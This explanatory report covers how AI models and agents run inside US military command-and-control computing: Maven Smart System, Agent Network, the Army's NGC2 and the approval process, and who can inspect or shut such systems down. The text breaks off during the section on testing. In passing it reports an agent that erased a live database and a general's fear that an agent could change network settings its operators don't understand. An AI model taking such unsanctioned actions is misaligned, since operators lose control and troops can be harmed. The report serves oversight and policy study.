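# AI systems inside military command-and-control computing: who can inspect them and who can shut them down

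## Command and control and the computers it runs on

Command and control (C2) is the exercise of a commander's authority over assigned forces, along with the people, procedures and equipment it requires. That equipment once consisted of radios, telephones and paper maps, but it has included computers for decades. Armed forces now run artificial intelligence (AI) on those computers to pick out vehicles in drone footage, keep the map of a battle current, or draft plans for a staff to choose from. In June 2026 the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War) launched Agent Network, a project in which AI programs will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) cite that launch in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* as a reason to ask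 how much confidence anyone can have in such software before using it.

Who can inspect the software and who can shut it down depends a good deal on where it runs. A program's developer may be able to monitor and update it on a commercial cloud, but cannot do either when the program runs on a warship's own servers and the ship has lost its satellite link. Most public documents on these arrangements come from the United States, so outsiders can study mainly American networks and computing plans.

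### Setting intent and adjusting to events

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-0.1, Command and Control* (2025) gives the official American definition of command and control (C2), which requires a properly designated commander, forces under that commander, and a mission. In the manual, a C2 system includes personnel, facilities, communications and procedures as well as equipment, so the term covers far more than software. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022) describes C2 more simply, as how the Pentagon makes operational decisions.

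*Understanding Command and Control* (Alberts and Hayes, 2006) distinguishes command from control with the example of heating a room. Someone chooses a temperature, which is command, and a thermostat keeps the room at that temperature by turning the heating on or off, which is control. In a military operation, command sets the intent, meaning the operation's purpose and the acceptable risk, and assigns the initial roles, resources and rules. Control checks whether the operation is on track and makes adjustments within the limits set by command. For example, moving a frigate to cover a gap in a convoy's screen is control, but ordering the escorts to leave the convoy and hunt a submarine is command because it changes the intent. NATO puts consultation before command and control because several governments have to agree on the purpose.

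The U.S. Air Force uses "control" in another sense. In its doctrine, control is an authority that a commander holds, and a radar aircraft that directs fighters is doing "battle management". The difference matters for software, which can perform control as an activity, as a thermostat does, but never holds control as an authority, however many adjustments it makes. An official who promises that humans will remain in control could mean that humans will perform the activity themselves, which limits what the software does, or only that they will keep the authority, which does not.

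### Model, agent and deployed system

A naval task group is a set of warships that operate together under one commander. It needs a shared map of the ships, aircraft and submarines around it, which navies call the common operating picture. In an example from Richard and colleagues, an AI system maintains this map from surface radar, airborne surveillance, submarine acoustic sensors and allied reports. The system also keeps the map from one watch to the next, so incoming operators start with a current picture.

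The example is hypothetical but plausible. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in *Written Statement for the Record* that his office and US European Command had developed a version of Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI-assisted command software, to replace that command's older operating picture.

The *model* is the trained AI program at the centre of the system. It turns an input, such as a radar return and a few lines of text, into a prediction, a sentence or a choice. On its own, it has no connection to the radar and no record of earlier events.

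An *agent* is a model joined to memory, tools and a control loop so it can carry out a task in many steps. The tools are functions that the software can call, such as a query to the aircraft overhead, a search of allied reports, or a new entry on the map. The control loop feeds the result of each call back into the model, which produces the next step. Suppose the radar shows a contact that matches nothing on the map. The agent retrieves a six-hour-old record of a fishing vessel nearby. It queries the aircraft, which cannot see through the cloud. It then searches the allied reports, finds a vessel of about the right length, and labels the contact as a probable fishing vessel. This sequence of steps and tool calls is the agent's *trajectory*, but the map shows the operator only the label.

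The *deployed system* consists of the agents and models, the operators, and the computers underneath, all working together in service. Richard and colleagues stress that some behaviour appears only at this level and is hard to attribute to any one component. In the fishing-vessel case, the contact could be a minelayer even if the memory returned a true record, the model matched the lengths correctly, and the watch officer reasonably trusted a label that had been right all week.

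Richard and colleagues suggest that even an agent that only updates a map may affect command. They borrow from Alberts and Hayes the idea that any C2 arrangement is defined by who decides what, who communicates with whom, and who knows what, and they argue that an agent shifts all three, often without an explicit decision by the organisation. By selecting which sources to query, the agent determines what information the commander reasons from. It has no authority in the Air Force's sense, but it has taken over a choice that a staff officer used to make.

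### The host system and its three networks

The *host system* is the set of military computers, networks and data stores on which an AI component runs. For the naval agent, that means the ship's servers and internal network, the radar and sonar feeds, the store of past contacts and the satellite link to shore. The host determines which tools the agent can access, what gets saved, and who holds the administrator's password.

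The host also has weaknesses of its own. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton directs the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the Pentagon's network. In September 2026 he told a conference that the armed forces had put off maintaining their networks for three decades, as DefenseScoop reported in *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in 'potential peril'* (2026). He added that attackers with AI can now chain together vulnerabilities that look insignificant individually. An intruder who gets into the host could mislead the agent by altering the records it reads, without touching the model.

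American forces divide their computing by secrecy. DISA's *Network Services*, a catalogue page archived in 2012, matches the three main networks to three levels:

- NIPRNet, the Non-classified Internet Protocol Router Network, carries sensitive but unclassified data: personnel matters, ordinary email, much of logistics. It exchanges traffic with the public internet through guarded gateways.
- SIPRNet, the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network, carries data up to secret, which takes in a large share of operational planning and orders.
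- JWICS, the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, carries top secret data, including intelligence that a reader may see only with additional, specific clearances.

A supplier whose model serves users at all three classification levels will normally need a separate installation at each. The installations have different users, data and records, and they can end up running different versions. An inspector who examines the unclassified copy learns something about the model but little about what the top secret copy does in daily use.

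### What an air gap prevents, and how things cross it

An *air gap* is the separation of a network from the internet and from less trusted networks. In the strict sense, no cable or radio link joins the two sides. People also use the term loosely for networks such as SIPRNet, which span the world and pass some data to other networks through controlled gateways. The loose usage can mislead because even well-guarded gateways connect the networks.

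A true air gap stops an outsider on the internet from connecting directly to the machines inside. It also stops software on those machines from sending data out to its maker, and stops the maker from pushing in an update or a shutdown command.

An air gap does much less against anything that people carry across it. In 2008 malicious code reached classified American military networks after someone plugged an infected flash drive into a laptop at a base in the Middle East, as William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, later acknowledged. An air gap does not protect against a hidden flaw in a model that staff have installed on purpose, or against an insider with a valid account. Nor does it limit what an agent does with the systems on its own side of the gap. A hostile ship can also feed false data to the naval agent through its sensors, by broadcasting a false name and position, without access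 to any computer on the network.

Staff can move data and software across on a disk, through a *data diode* (a device whose hardware lets data flow in only one direction), or through a *cross-domain guard* (a gateway that checks each file or message against a set of rules and passes or blocks it). The supplier of a model would typically deliver a new version as a file with a digital signature. Staff on the less secret side would verify the signature and scan the file for malicious code before it crosses, and staff on the other side would verify it again, test it and install it. A scanner that looks for known malicious code can't show how the model will behave, because a model is mostly a very large table of numbers.

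Moving things out of a secret network is harder than moving them in, because anything that leaves must be checked for secrets. Error reports and usage records therefore leave slowly, in edited form, or never. As a result, the supplier, already barred from handling the system, also can't tell how it is doing.

### Three tiers of computing

In his May 2026 statement Stanley set out a plan called the AI Arsenal, which sorts the Pentagon's future AI computing by size and by distance from the fighting.

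| Tier | Planned power | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| National centres | 100 megawatts or more | Training the largest models on classified data |
| Regional centres | 10 megawatts or more | Adapting models to one region's equipment or dialects, and linking the national centres to forward units |
| Mobile units | Up to 1 megawatt each | Analysing drone footage, sensor data and intercepted signals on the spot |

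Electric power is a fair proxy for AI computing, since the supply to a site limits how many chips it can run and cool. One megawatt is enough, very roughly, for several hundred of the most powerful AI chips now on sale. The mobile tier is broad. Stanley lists trucks, rail, ships and backpacks, and a backpack full of batteries can hardly sustain a kilowatt. Any model that runs on a backpack will be far smaller than those from a national centre, so good test results for the large model are weak evidence of how well the small one works.

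The large centres were still a plan when he spoke. They are to be built on federal land next to new power plants on military bases, and in the meantime the Pentagon is working with industry to use existing capacity. Work was further along on *edge nodes*, which are computers placed with forward units that can keep working when they lose their link to headquarters. His office was already installing edge nodes linked to Maven Smart System with units in the Middle East, and four more were to follow within days or weeks.

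The link will fail sooner or later. An enemy can jam it, and a ship may cut it because radio transmissions reveal the ship's position. The computers at the other end can also fail. Early in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in 2026, Iranian drones and missiles targeted commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. U.S. Air Force doctrine, written before those attacks, warns that relying exclusively on one headquarters for a whole theatre creates a vulnerability and a target. It tells commanders to delegate authority so that lower units can plan and direct operations when communications fail. For now, this delegation is conditional, and control through the central air operations centre remains the preferred method.

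If the naval agent's link to shore breaks, the copy aboard keeps running with its last software version, its last instructions and whatever data the ship's own sensors provide. Nobody ashore can read its trajectory until the ship reconnects, and an order to shut it down has to reach someone on the ship by another route. In practice, control of the system passes to the people in the same compartment as the server, who may know the least about how it works.

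### The people and organisations involved

The *operator* is the military user who directs the agent or acts on its output, in this case the watch officer in front of the map. The *commander* sets the intent and answers for what the task group does. An *authorising official* accepts the system's security risk and allows it to run by signing an authorisation to operate. That official is usually ashore and may never see the map.

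Two kinds of company build the software. The *supplier*, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, makes the model. The *integrator*, such as Palantir or Anduril, builds the model into a military system by connecting it to data, tools and screens. When the agent mislabels a ship, the fault could lie with either company or in how their work combines, as when the integrator gives the model a tool that the supplier never tested it with.

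*Outside inspectors*, such as inspectors general, parliamentary committees and national auditors, belong to none of these groups. They generally start work after the event, with whatever clearances and records they can get.

### Seeing, examining, changing and stopping

People who debate military AI in public tend to use the word "oversight" for four separate powers. A person can hold any of these powers without the others.

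*Seeing* what a system does means observing its outputs and actions, live or afterwards. The watch officer sees the label on the contact. Somebody with access to the stored trajectory also sees that the aircraft had no view and that the match was based on length alone. Both can truthfully claim to monitor the agent, but only the person with access to the trajectory could have caught the mistake.

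To *examine* how a system works takes more: access to the model, its instructions and its tools, and the freedom to run it on test cases and compare the results. Even with full access, developers of the most advanced models cannot tell from a model's internals why it behaves as it does, as Richard and colleagues note. Developers therefore mostly give the model selected inputs and observe its outputs. An examiner on land who feeds the naval agent a thousand invented contacts learns how it handles those contacts, but not necessarily how it would handle others.

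To *change* a system is to alter its model, instructions, permissions or data. The integrator can do much of this without being able to see a single live contact. An agent with the right tools can also change its own host. Stanton worried that an agent could adjust a network setting for reasons its operators did not understand, and that an infantryman under fire would lose his radio as a result. He said he would not let anyone release an agent on his network without knowing what it was doing.

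Stopping a system can mean several things. The watch officer may be able to ignore or pause the agent, an administrator aboard can end the process, the authorising official can withdraw permission, and the supplier can decline to provide the next version. These acts take anywhere from seconds to months to take effect, and none of them requires understanding what went wrong. They also don't correct the map, so the probable fishing vessel stays where the agent put it until somebody checks.

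## How AI models and agents are built into command systems

Maven Smart System is the clearest public example of AI inside a command system, because American forces have used it in war and the Pentagon has demonstrated it openly. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 when its drones were recording more video than its analysts could watch. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-integration company, took over soon afterwards and is still the main integrator, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The Pentagon still uses "Maven" for the whole programme, which also develops image-recognition models. Maven Smart System is the software that shows those models' output on a map, alongside the other information a staff needs.

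Targeting staffs used to move information by hand between eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, estimated that analysts spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. An assessment quoted by CSIS found that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven's software to match the best targeting cell of the Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Because this compares exercises with a war, it is better evidence that the software saves labour than that it leads to equally good decisions.

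### One detection, step by step

Suppose a drone films a road where a truck-mounted missile launcher is parked among ordinary trucks. The launcher is made up, but the steps in this example follow the Pentagon's public demonstrations as CSIS describes them.

The drone's video first appears on a single map alongside satellite images, radar tracks, intercepted signals and written reports. In 2024 the installation at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. CSIS takes that figure from the journalist Katrina Manson, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since risen significantly. People have chosen where the drone flies and which sources to connect, and no model has determined anything yet. A launcher that no source covers will not appear on the map.

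An image-recognition model then searches the video and draws a yellow box around anything that resembles an object its developers trained it to find. Such models usually give each object a label and a score, and the software displays only objects that score above a threshold, so it determines which objects get a person's attention. People choose the threshold beforehand, and no setting is free of errors. Suppose a day's video contains 10,000 vehicles, of which 10 are launchers. A model that catches 90 percent of launchers and mistakes 1 percent of other vehicles for launchers will mark 9 launchers and about 100 other vehicles. Only about one box in twelve is then correct, even though the model classifies 99 percent of the vehicles correctly. A higher threshold would remove many of the false boxes, but it would also hide some launchers.

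Next, an analyst looks at the box and accepts, corrects or rejects the label. This human check is the main protection against the hundred mislabelled lorries. It does little to catch a launcher the model missed, because the model drew no box for the analyst to review.

Even after a launcher has been correctly identified, somebody still has to decide whether it is hostile, whether it is worth striking and whether the law of war allows the strike. Accounts differ on how much software contributes to these decisions. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, writes that the Pentagon has reportedly used AI in Iran to recommend hundreds of targets, rank them by importance and evaluate whether striking them would be legal. That account is second-hand, and the Pentagon stresses that people make the decisions. The two accounts could both be true, because a commander can personally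 approve every target on a list that software compiled and ranked.

Once the launcher is a target, a recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could hit it. The user can compare the options by time to strike, distance and fuel, then picks one. Information about civilians is available in the same interface, but CSIS's examples of ranking criteria do not include the risk to them. If the algorithm leaves out that risk, the user has to notice it and choose a lower-ranked weapon.

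Finally, the user orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result through drones or other sensors. A human both gives the order and judges its effect, but this review may not expose an earlier mistake, since a burnt-out lorry can look much like a burnt-out launcher. The software never releases a weapon by itself in this workflow, but at each step it narrows what the next person sees.

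### How widely American forces use Maven

Maven is well past the experimental stage. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported a contract to extend it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American operations by region or function. *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that every combatant command was using it by March 2026.

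The number of users is less certain. Stanley told Congress in May 2026 that there were over 50,000. CSIS estimates roughly 80,000, based on a reported 20,000 in May 2025 and Palantir's claim that the total doubles every six months. A later official statement suggests that CSIS was closer. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said in September that Maven had grown from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000. Steady exponential growth between those two figures would give about 70,000 in May, so Stanley may have been repeating an old number or giving a safe minimum.

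None of these totals distinguishes active users from account holders. The Marine Corps has given a figure for actual use by its own force, about 5,500 Marines in a single month last summer, according to Terrill (2026) in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. Until October, the Marines' licence covered only certain commands, and only on SIPRNet, the secret network. It now covers the whole service on any network that a user may access. The Marines have also replaced manual filing of situation reports with a Maven application, so in addition to targeting, the software now handles some of the routine reporting that commanders depend on.

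### The language-model layer

An image-recognition model can mark a launcher but cannot answer a question about it. To ask questions, Maven's users need a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. They reach one through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), software that connects the users, the data and the model.

The model cannot access Maven's data directly. If an analyst asks what has crossed a certain bridge since Tuesday, software like AIP has to find the relevant records, combine them with the question and pass everything to the model as text. The model returns either an answer or a request for another search. Uploaded documents reach the model in much the same way.

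Detections can pass through this layer too. Palantir described two examples in March 2026. In one, Maven took in detections from another company's AI system, and users could then question an AIP agent about them. In the other, an agent received detections from a drone's sensors and recommended next steps. A language model that works from detection records receives a description of the launcher, not the image. If the record gives the label "launcher" with a score of 0.62 and the model writes "there is a launcher by the bridge", the analyst can't tell from that sentence that the detection was uncertain.

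Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models can process thousands of detections and find patterns in them over time. This is useful because no analyst could read that many detections, but it also means an analyst can check the model's conclusion only by sampling a few of them.

Unpublished Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed describe three tools for working with language models inside Maven:

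- *Maven Threads* lets a user put questions and other tasks to a model using documents that the user uploads.
- *Maven Agent Studio* provides interactive assistants with access to an organisation's own information and tools. A logistics staff might build one that looks up fuel stocks and drafts a resupply request.
- *Maven Logic* lets people build, test and release functions that use a language model, without writing code. One function might read a situation report and extract the unit, place and time for a database.

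An officer who opens Maven Threads knows that a model is answering, but may not notice when a function built in Maven Logic has used a model to fill in a database field. The person who builds an assistant makes decisions that professional software developers used to make, such as which tools it can call and whether it needs someone's approval before it changes a record.

Language models are also used in sharing intelligence. A Maven feature called Machine-Assisted Disclosure tracks requests to release information to other countries, sends approved products to partner networks, and includes a policy library that uses a language model. If the model gets a rule wrong, an ally could receive intelligence it should not have or miss intelligence it needs.

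Palantir has demonstrated more capabilities than there is evidence of militaries using. In 2023 Vice described a promotional video in which an operator used a chatbot to send out a drone, generate several plans of attack and organise jamming of enemy communications. CSIS treats the video as an illustration of capabilities Palantir was planning. Later demonstrations, which NDTV described from a Wired report, begin with an alert about unusual enemy activity in radar or satellite images, which an analyst then discusses with the chatbot. News organisations have reported that American forces used Anthropic's model Claude through Maven during the war with Iran, but those reports do not establish that the full workflow in the videos was used in combat. An unnamed official told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. There is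 no description of how these gains were measured, so the claim is best read as an insider's impression.

Maven used Claude as its language model until a contract dispute led the Pentagon to order Claude's removal in 2026. Palantir says its software works with many models, but models can respond differently to the same instructions, so replacing one could change the behaviour of every assistant and function built on it.

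### When agents replace single queries

An analyst who uses a chatbot asks a question, reads the answer and decides what to ask next. An agent makes those intermediate decisions itself, and an agent that runs continuously can start work without anyone asking it to.

The Pentagon launched Agent Network, which is meant to work continuously, on 25 June 2026. Officials say in the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* that its agents will present commanders with options within seconds. The network is built on Palantir's command software and on software from Lumbra, a smaller company, that coordinates agents. Work will start with military decision-making and "predictive targeting", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. The Pentagon wants units to use a common network of agents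 instead of each building their own.

Officials add that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". That assurance covers the last steps in the Maven workflow, while the agents would mostly change the earlier ones. In the launcher example, an agent could compare the detection with last week's intercepted signals, infer that the launcher was about to move, and present a strike option that nobody had requested. The commander would still choose. But, as with the naval agent's map, the commander might not see which signals the agent had compared or which explanations it had discarded.

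Long chains of steps also give errors more chances to spread. If each of 20 steps has a 98 percent chance of being right, and the errors are independent, all 20 will be right only about two times in three (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). Real agents don't fit this calculation exactly, because they sometimes catch their own mistakes, which improves the odds, and sometimes build on them, which makes later errors more likely. Still, a model that does well on single questions may do much worse on a long task.

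Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) describes a more basic objection from Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP. A language model can perform only a limited amount of computation for each token (a word or part of a word), however hard the problem is. Computer scientists have proved that some problems need more computation than any such fixed limit allows. Sikka argues that a model given one of these problems will inevitably produce false answers.

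Military planning involves many hard problems. For example, if a staff can send each of ten weapons against any of ten targets, there are ten billion possible allocations, and each extra weapon multiplies that number by ten. Sikka's argument is strongest for a model working alone, because an agent can pass the allocation to an ordinary optimisation program, much as Maven leaves the ranking of weapons to a dedicated algorithm. The agent could still fail to call the program or give it the wrong inputs.

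Illia Pashkov, who edits a publication about AI agents, told Defense One that he had seen agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon. He also cited a company whose agent erased a live database. Both examples come from outside the armed forces, and the Pentagon's launch statement does not establish that any commander had yet used Agent Network. Stanley calls the project "warfighting AI at operational scale" in the statement, but it also mentions testing still to come during development and fielding. His office and US European Command are also developing an initiative he calls "Agentic Warfighting", which he presented to Congress as a next step.

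Army Cyber Command already uses some narrower agents on the Army's part of the Pentagon's network, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*. The effort began in April 2026 with a few roles, such as data engineer, and the command has since planned a whole cyber protection team of agents. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, its commander, said in October that a human was in the loop for all the agents' work, and that his staff was deciding task by task what the agents could do alone. The agents help run and defend the network that other command software depends on, so a mistake by one could affect systems that contain no AI.

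A Pentagon task force has built other agents alongside the units that need them. Its leader, Captain Ryan Hetrick, said one agent cut a cyber task at the 101st Airborne Division from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. He said another, built for a federal World Cup task force, cut the time to file a spot report (a brief account of an event on the ground) from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Hetrick gave no error rates, so it is unclear whether the faster reports were as accurate.

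### What the Pentagon's agent count includes

Stanley told Congress that the Pentagon had deployed over 60,000 agents through GenAI.mil, its portal to commercial AI models. Most of these agents probably have little in common with Agent Network. In *Gemini for Government*, Kelly (2026) announced that Google had added Agent Designer, a tool for building agents for unclassified work, to the portal in March 2026. A user describes a task in ordinary language, and the tool builds an agent to do it.

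The products vary a good deal. *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Designer’ Tool on GenAI.mil Platform to Expand AI Access* (CDO Magazine, 2026) calls them customised assistants but adds that they can perform multi-step tasks. Stanley's examples were agents that search the US Code or give guidance on the law of armed conflict. A chatbot with saved instructions and a folder of documents could do either job. Such a chatbot may have no tools or control loop, in which case it is not an agent in the strict sense.

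Officials have also given different counts of the agents. A Pentagon official put the number at over 103,000 by mid-April, a month before Stanley's testimony, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). Jacob Glassman, another senior official, put it at 100,000 in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). The April officials were counting agents that people had built. Stanley counted those that the platform had "deployed", a term his statement does not define, so his lower figure may leave out drafts and abandoned experiments.

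Usage is a better guide than either total. The official who spoke to Breaking Defense reported about 180,000 sessions a week (one person using one agent once). That is fewer than two for each agent built. Since a popular agent may account for thousands of sessions, a large share of the others must have gone unused.

Counts of GenAI.mil users also conflict. In September, Mazol said that 1.7 million people had used the portal since its launch, about half a million of them nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). The same week, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a weekly count higher than Mazol's total since launch. At least one of these figures must be out of date or count something else.

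Much of this is office work, but some of it bears on command decisions. According to Breaking Defense, popular uses include drafting staff estimates, the formal assessments of what an operation would require. A commander may rely on such an estimate when choosing a plan, so an omission that the reviewing officer misses could affect the choice.

For now, secrecy rules keep the portal's agents away from Maven's classified feeds. ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on the portal in August 2026, and all three are approved for sensitive but unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Mazol said the Pentagon also plans to put frontier models, the most advanced commercial ones, on its secret and top secret networks. If staff can then build agents on those networks as freely as on the unclassified one, the agents could work with operational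 plans and intelligence.

An unnamed intelligence security official told Defense One that many Pentagon offices were starting to deploy agents and that governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

### The Army's shared data layer

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the US Army's replacement for its existing command software. Maven gathers data for users of one application, whereas NGC2 is meant to give every sensor, weapon and application in a unit the same data.

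AI models and agents connect to command systems mainly through the common data layer. Raft, one of the companies involved, provides registries of the available data and services, and tools that convert data between formats. Anduril's Lattice and Palantir's Foundry form a "data mesh" that links forward computers with the cloud. According to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026), Anduril leads work on the layer, while Anduril and Lockheed Martin each fit the full set of hardware, networks and applications to one Army division. Lattice will carry AI models as well as data and applications, according to DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline*.

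An AI developer can connect a model to the layer once instead of building a separate link to each radar or drone. The model's output can go back into the layer for other applications to use. If a model labels a vehicle as a launcher, the artillery, airspace and logistics applications can all receive that label within moments, even if it is wrong. Users cannot tell a model's guess from a scout's sighting unless each application also records where the label came from.

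The layer also affects how much an agent can reach, so its access controls matter more than those of any single application. An internal Army memo in 2025 criticised the security of an early NGC2 prototype. Access rules for individual files may not be enough. MeriTalk reports an example from Garrett Lee, a vice-president at the software company Broadcom: an AI system that can read maintenance schedules, supply data, readiness figures and deployment plans could work out which units are about to run into trouble. That conclusion appears in no single document and may be more sensitive than any of them.

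In a May 2026 exercise, the Army's 4th Infantry Division in Colorado tested NGC2 on more than 160 forward computers and 2,500 devices, with 40 applications, under simulated cyber and electronic attack (Military Times, *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army’s next-gen battlefield command system*, 2026). After a larger exercise in California in July, the Army declared the system ready to expand. On 30 September it awarded Anduril $162.8 million, with options worth up to $1.8 billion over five years, to start fielding the data layer in I Corps, whose forces operate across the Indo-Pacific. Two weeks later it announced $93.6 million for nine companies to build applications (Ceder, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*, 2026).

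I Corps will be a harder test than Colorado, because its units may be thousands of miles apart with poor connections between them. When a link fails, separate parts of the layer can hold different data about the same battlefield. An agent at headquarters and one with a forward unit could then reach different conclusions, each reasonable given its data.

### NATO, Ukraine and China

NATO bought its own version of Maven Smart System in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters that runs the alliance's military operations. It said the software would support intelligence, targeting and planning, with language models among its tools, and that staff would begin using it within weeks. The announcement is good evidence that NATO bought the system and intended to use it in these ways. The American demonstrations show what such software can do, but not which functions NATO has switched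 on or which members' data its models can read.

Ukraine's Delta has been used in far more combat. Volunteers and the defence ministry developed it as a shared map that combines drone video, satellite images and soldiers' reports, and Ukrainian units use it to track Russian forces and coordinate their own. The ministry has also built an image-recognition platform called Avengers to find Russian equipment in video, and has claimed about 12,000 finds a week. Delta's wartime use is well established, but the Avengers figure comes from the ministry that built the platform, and it doesn't measure how many finds were correct or led to a strike. Delta also differs from the American systems in where it runs. In 2023 the Ukrainian government allowed parts of its cloud infrastructure to operate abroad, where they are safe from most Russian missiles but exposed to action by another country's courts and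 companies.

Outside researchers studying China's command systems depend mostly on procurement notices, military journals and foreign intelligence assessments. In its 2022 report on the Chinese military, the Pentagon described "multi-domain precision warfare", a concept in which AI and large data sets would help commanders find weak points in an opponent's forces and strike them. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology identified 343 AI-related contracts among Chinese military purchases from 2020, some of them for command and decision support. In 2024 the *South China Morning Post* reported that scientists at a Chinese military college had built an "AI commander" for simulated battles, and that it was confined to the laboratory. These sources show that the Chinese military wants AI in its command systems and is paying for research and equipment,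 but not which models its headquarters use today or what officers let those models decide.

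## Approval and testing before a system is used

Before software can run on an American military network, an authorising official has to give it an authorisation to operate. The official bases that decision on security, meaning whether an intruder could read, alter or disable the system. Test and evaluation, a separate process with its own staff and rules, checks whether the software does its job well. A command agent should go through both processes, and the Pentagon has been changing both since 2025.

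### From categorisation to signature

The procedure comes from the Risk Management Framework, which CDAO, the Pentagon's digital and AI office, lists as the cybersecurity framework for the department's systems. For the naval agent that maintains a task group's map, the steps would be roughly as follows.

The agent's owners first *categorise* the system. They rate the harm (low, moderate or high) that would follow if outsiders read its data, altered its data or made it unavailable. A false map could get a ship sunk, so the rating for altered data would surely be high.

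These ratings determine a starting set of *security controls*, which are safeguards from a federal catalogue of more than a thousand. One control might require two forms of identification at login, and another might set a deadline for installing patches. Engineers put the controls in place and write down how each one works.

An assessor then checks the controls by reading the documents, interviewing staff and running tests. Any control that fails goes on a list of weaknesses, with a date for fixing it.

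The authorising official reads the results and chooses from options that include full authorisation, authorisation with conditions, temporary permission for testing only, and refusal. An official can authorise a system with known weaknesses if the mission needs it badly enough, and the signature records who accepted that risk. Traditionally, a full authorisation lasts up to three years.

### Scanning in place of a periodic review

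SecureWorld's *The Pentagon's Shift to Continuous, Automated Cyber Risk Management* describes assessments that were out of date almost as soon as officials signed them.

Under *continuous authorisation*, the official approves a development pipeline, the chain of automated tools that turns programmers' code into a working release. Whenever a programmer changes the code, the tools scan it for known vulnerabilities, check where its components came from and run tests. A version that passes can go into service under the existing authorisation, possibly on the same day. The official follows the results on a dashboard and can withdraw the authorisation if the results get worse.

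In September 2025 the Pentagon announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. It spreads security work over five phases, from design to operations, and automatic monitoring begins when a system is deployed. Its ten principles include automation and the reuse of one system's assessment for another. The Pentagon said the result would be a "constant ATO posture", where ATO stands for authorisation to operate.

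In July 2026 the Department of War's online library of computing policy still listed the Risk Management Framework instruction, along with separate guidance on continuous authorisation. SecureWorld describes the construct as a replacement for the old framework, but officials are probably applying the new principles through the old rules for now.

The newest rules, set out in the Department of War's instruction *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), took effect on 8 September 2026. They require all software on the Pentagon's networks to have machine-readable evidence of its components, how its developers built it and how secure it is. The required checks include penetration testing, in which testers try to break in, and fuzz testing, in which they feed a program malformed inputs to see whether it fails. Once a development team has shared its evidence in the standard form, authorising officials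 elsewhere must accept it instead of repeating the assessment. This could save months, but a mistake in the first assessment could then affect other networks. Teams must still arrange periodic cyber tests by independent government testers.

### A secure system can still be wrong

Suppose the naval agent labels a minelayer as a fishing vessel while every security control works. It logs in with its own account, sends its queries over an encrypted link and writes the label to a database it has permission to change. Federal standards define a loss of integrity as the unauthorised modification or destruction of information. The agent's change is authorised, so even the high rating for altered data gives the assessor no reason to look for this mistake.

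The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) adapts the authorisation process for AI systems without changing its purpose. The guide's stated subject is cybersecurity risk, which includes attacks that fool a model but generally not mistakes that happen without an attacker.

An authorising official who doubted the agent's accuracy could still refuse to sign, because signing means accepting a risk to the mission. But the file would consist mostly of security evidence, so the official would have to think to ask for evidence of accuracy.

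Test and evaluation covers a system's accuracy. In *developmental testing*, engineers check whether a product meets its specification. In *operational testing*, military users try it in realistic conditions, and testers judge whether it is effective, suits its users and can survive an attack. The September 2026 instruction keeps both kinds of testing but ties them to the development pipeline. Operational testers must accept validated automated test results, security scans and data from live use as evidence "of sufficient operational fidelity". The wording leaves it unclear whether testers may judge that fidelity themselves or must assume it.

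Automated evidence suits ordinary software well. If a message-routing program passes a test today, the same version will almost certainly pass it tomorrow. An AI agent might fail a test that the same version passed the day before.

### What testers assume about a system

When the Pentagon launched Agent Network, it promised rigorous testing throughout development and fielding. Richard and colleagues studied how much confidence existing test methods could justify in such systems. They screened 26 public documents on testing AI and autonomous systems, mostly from the US, the UK and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. They counted a practice only if the document specified what testers examine, at what stage and against what criterion. For each method, they identified what it assumes about the system being tested. They also held about a dozen interviews with people who work in military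 testing, procurement, AI evaluation and policy.

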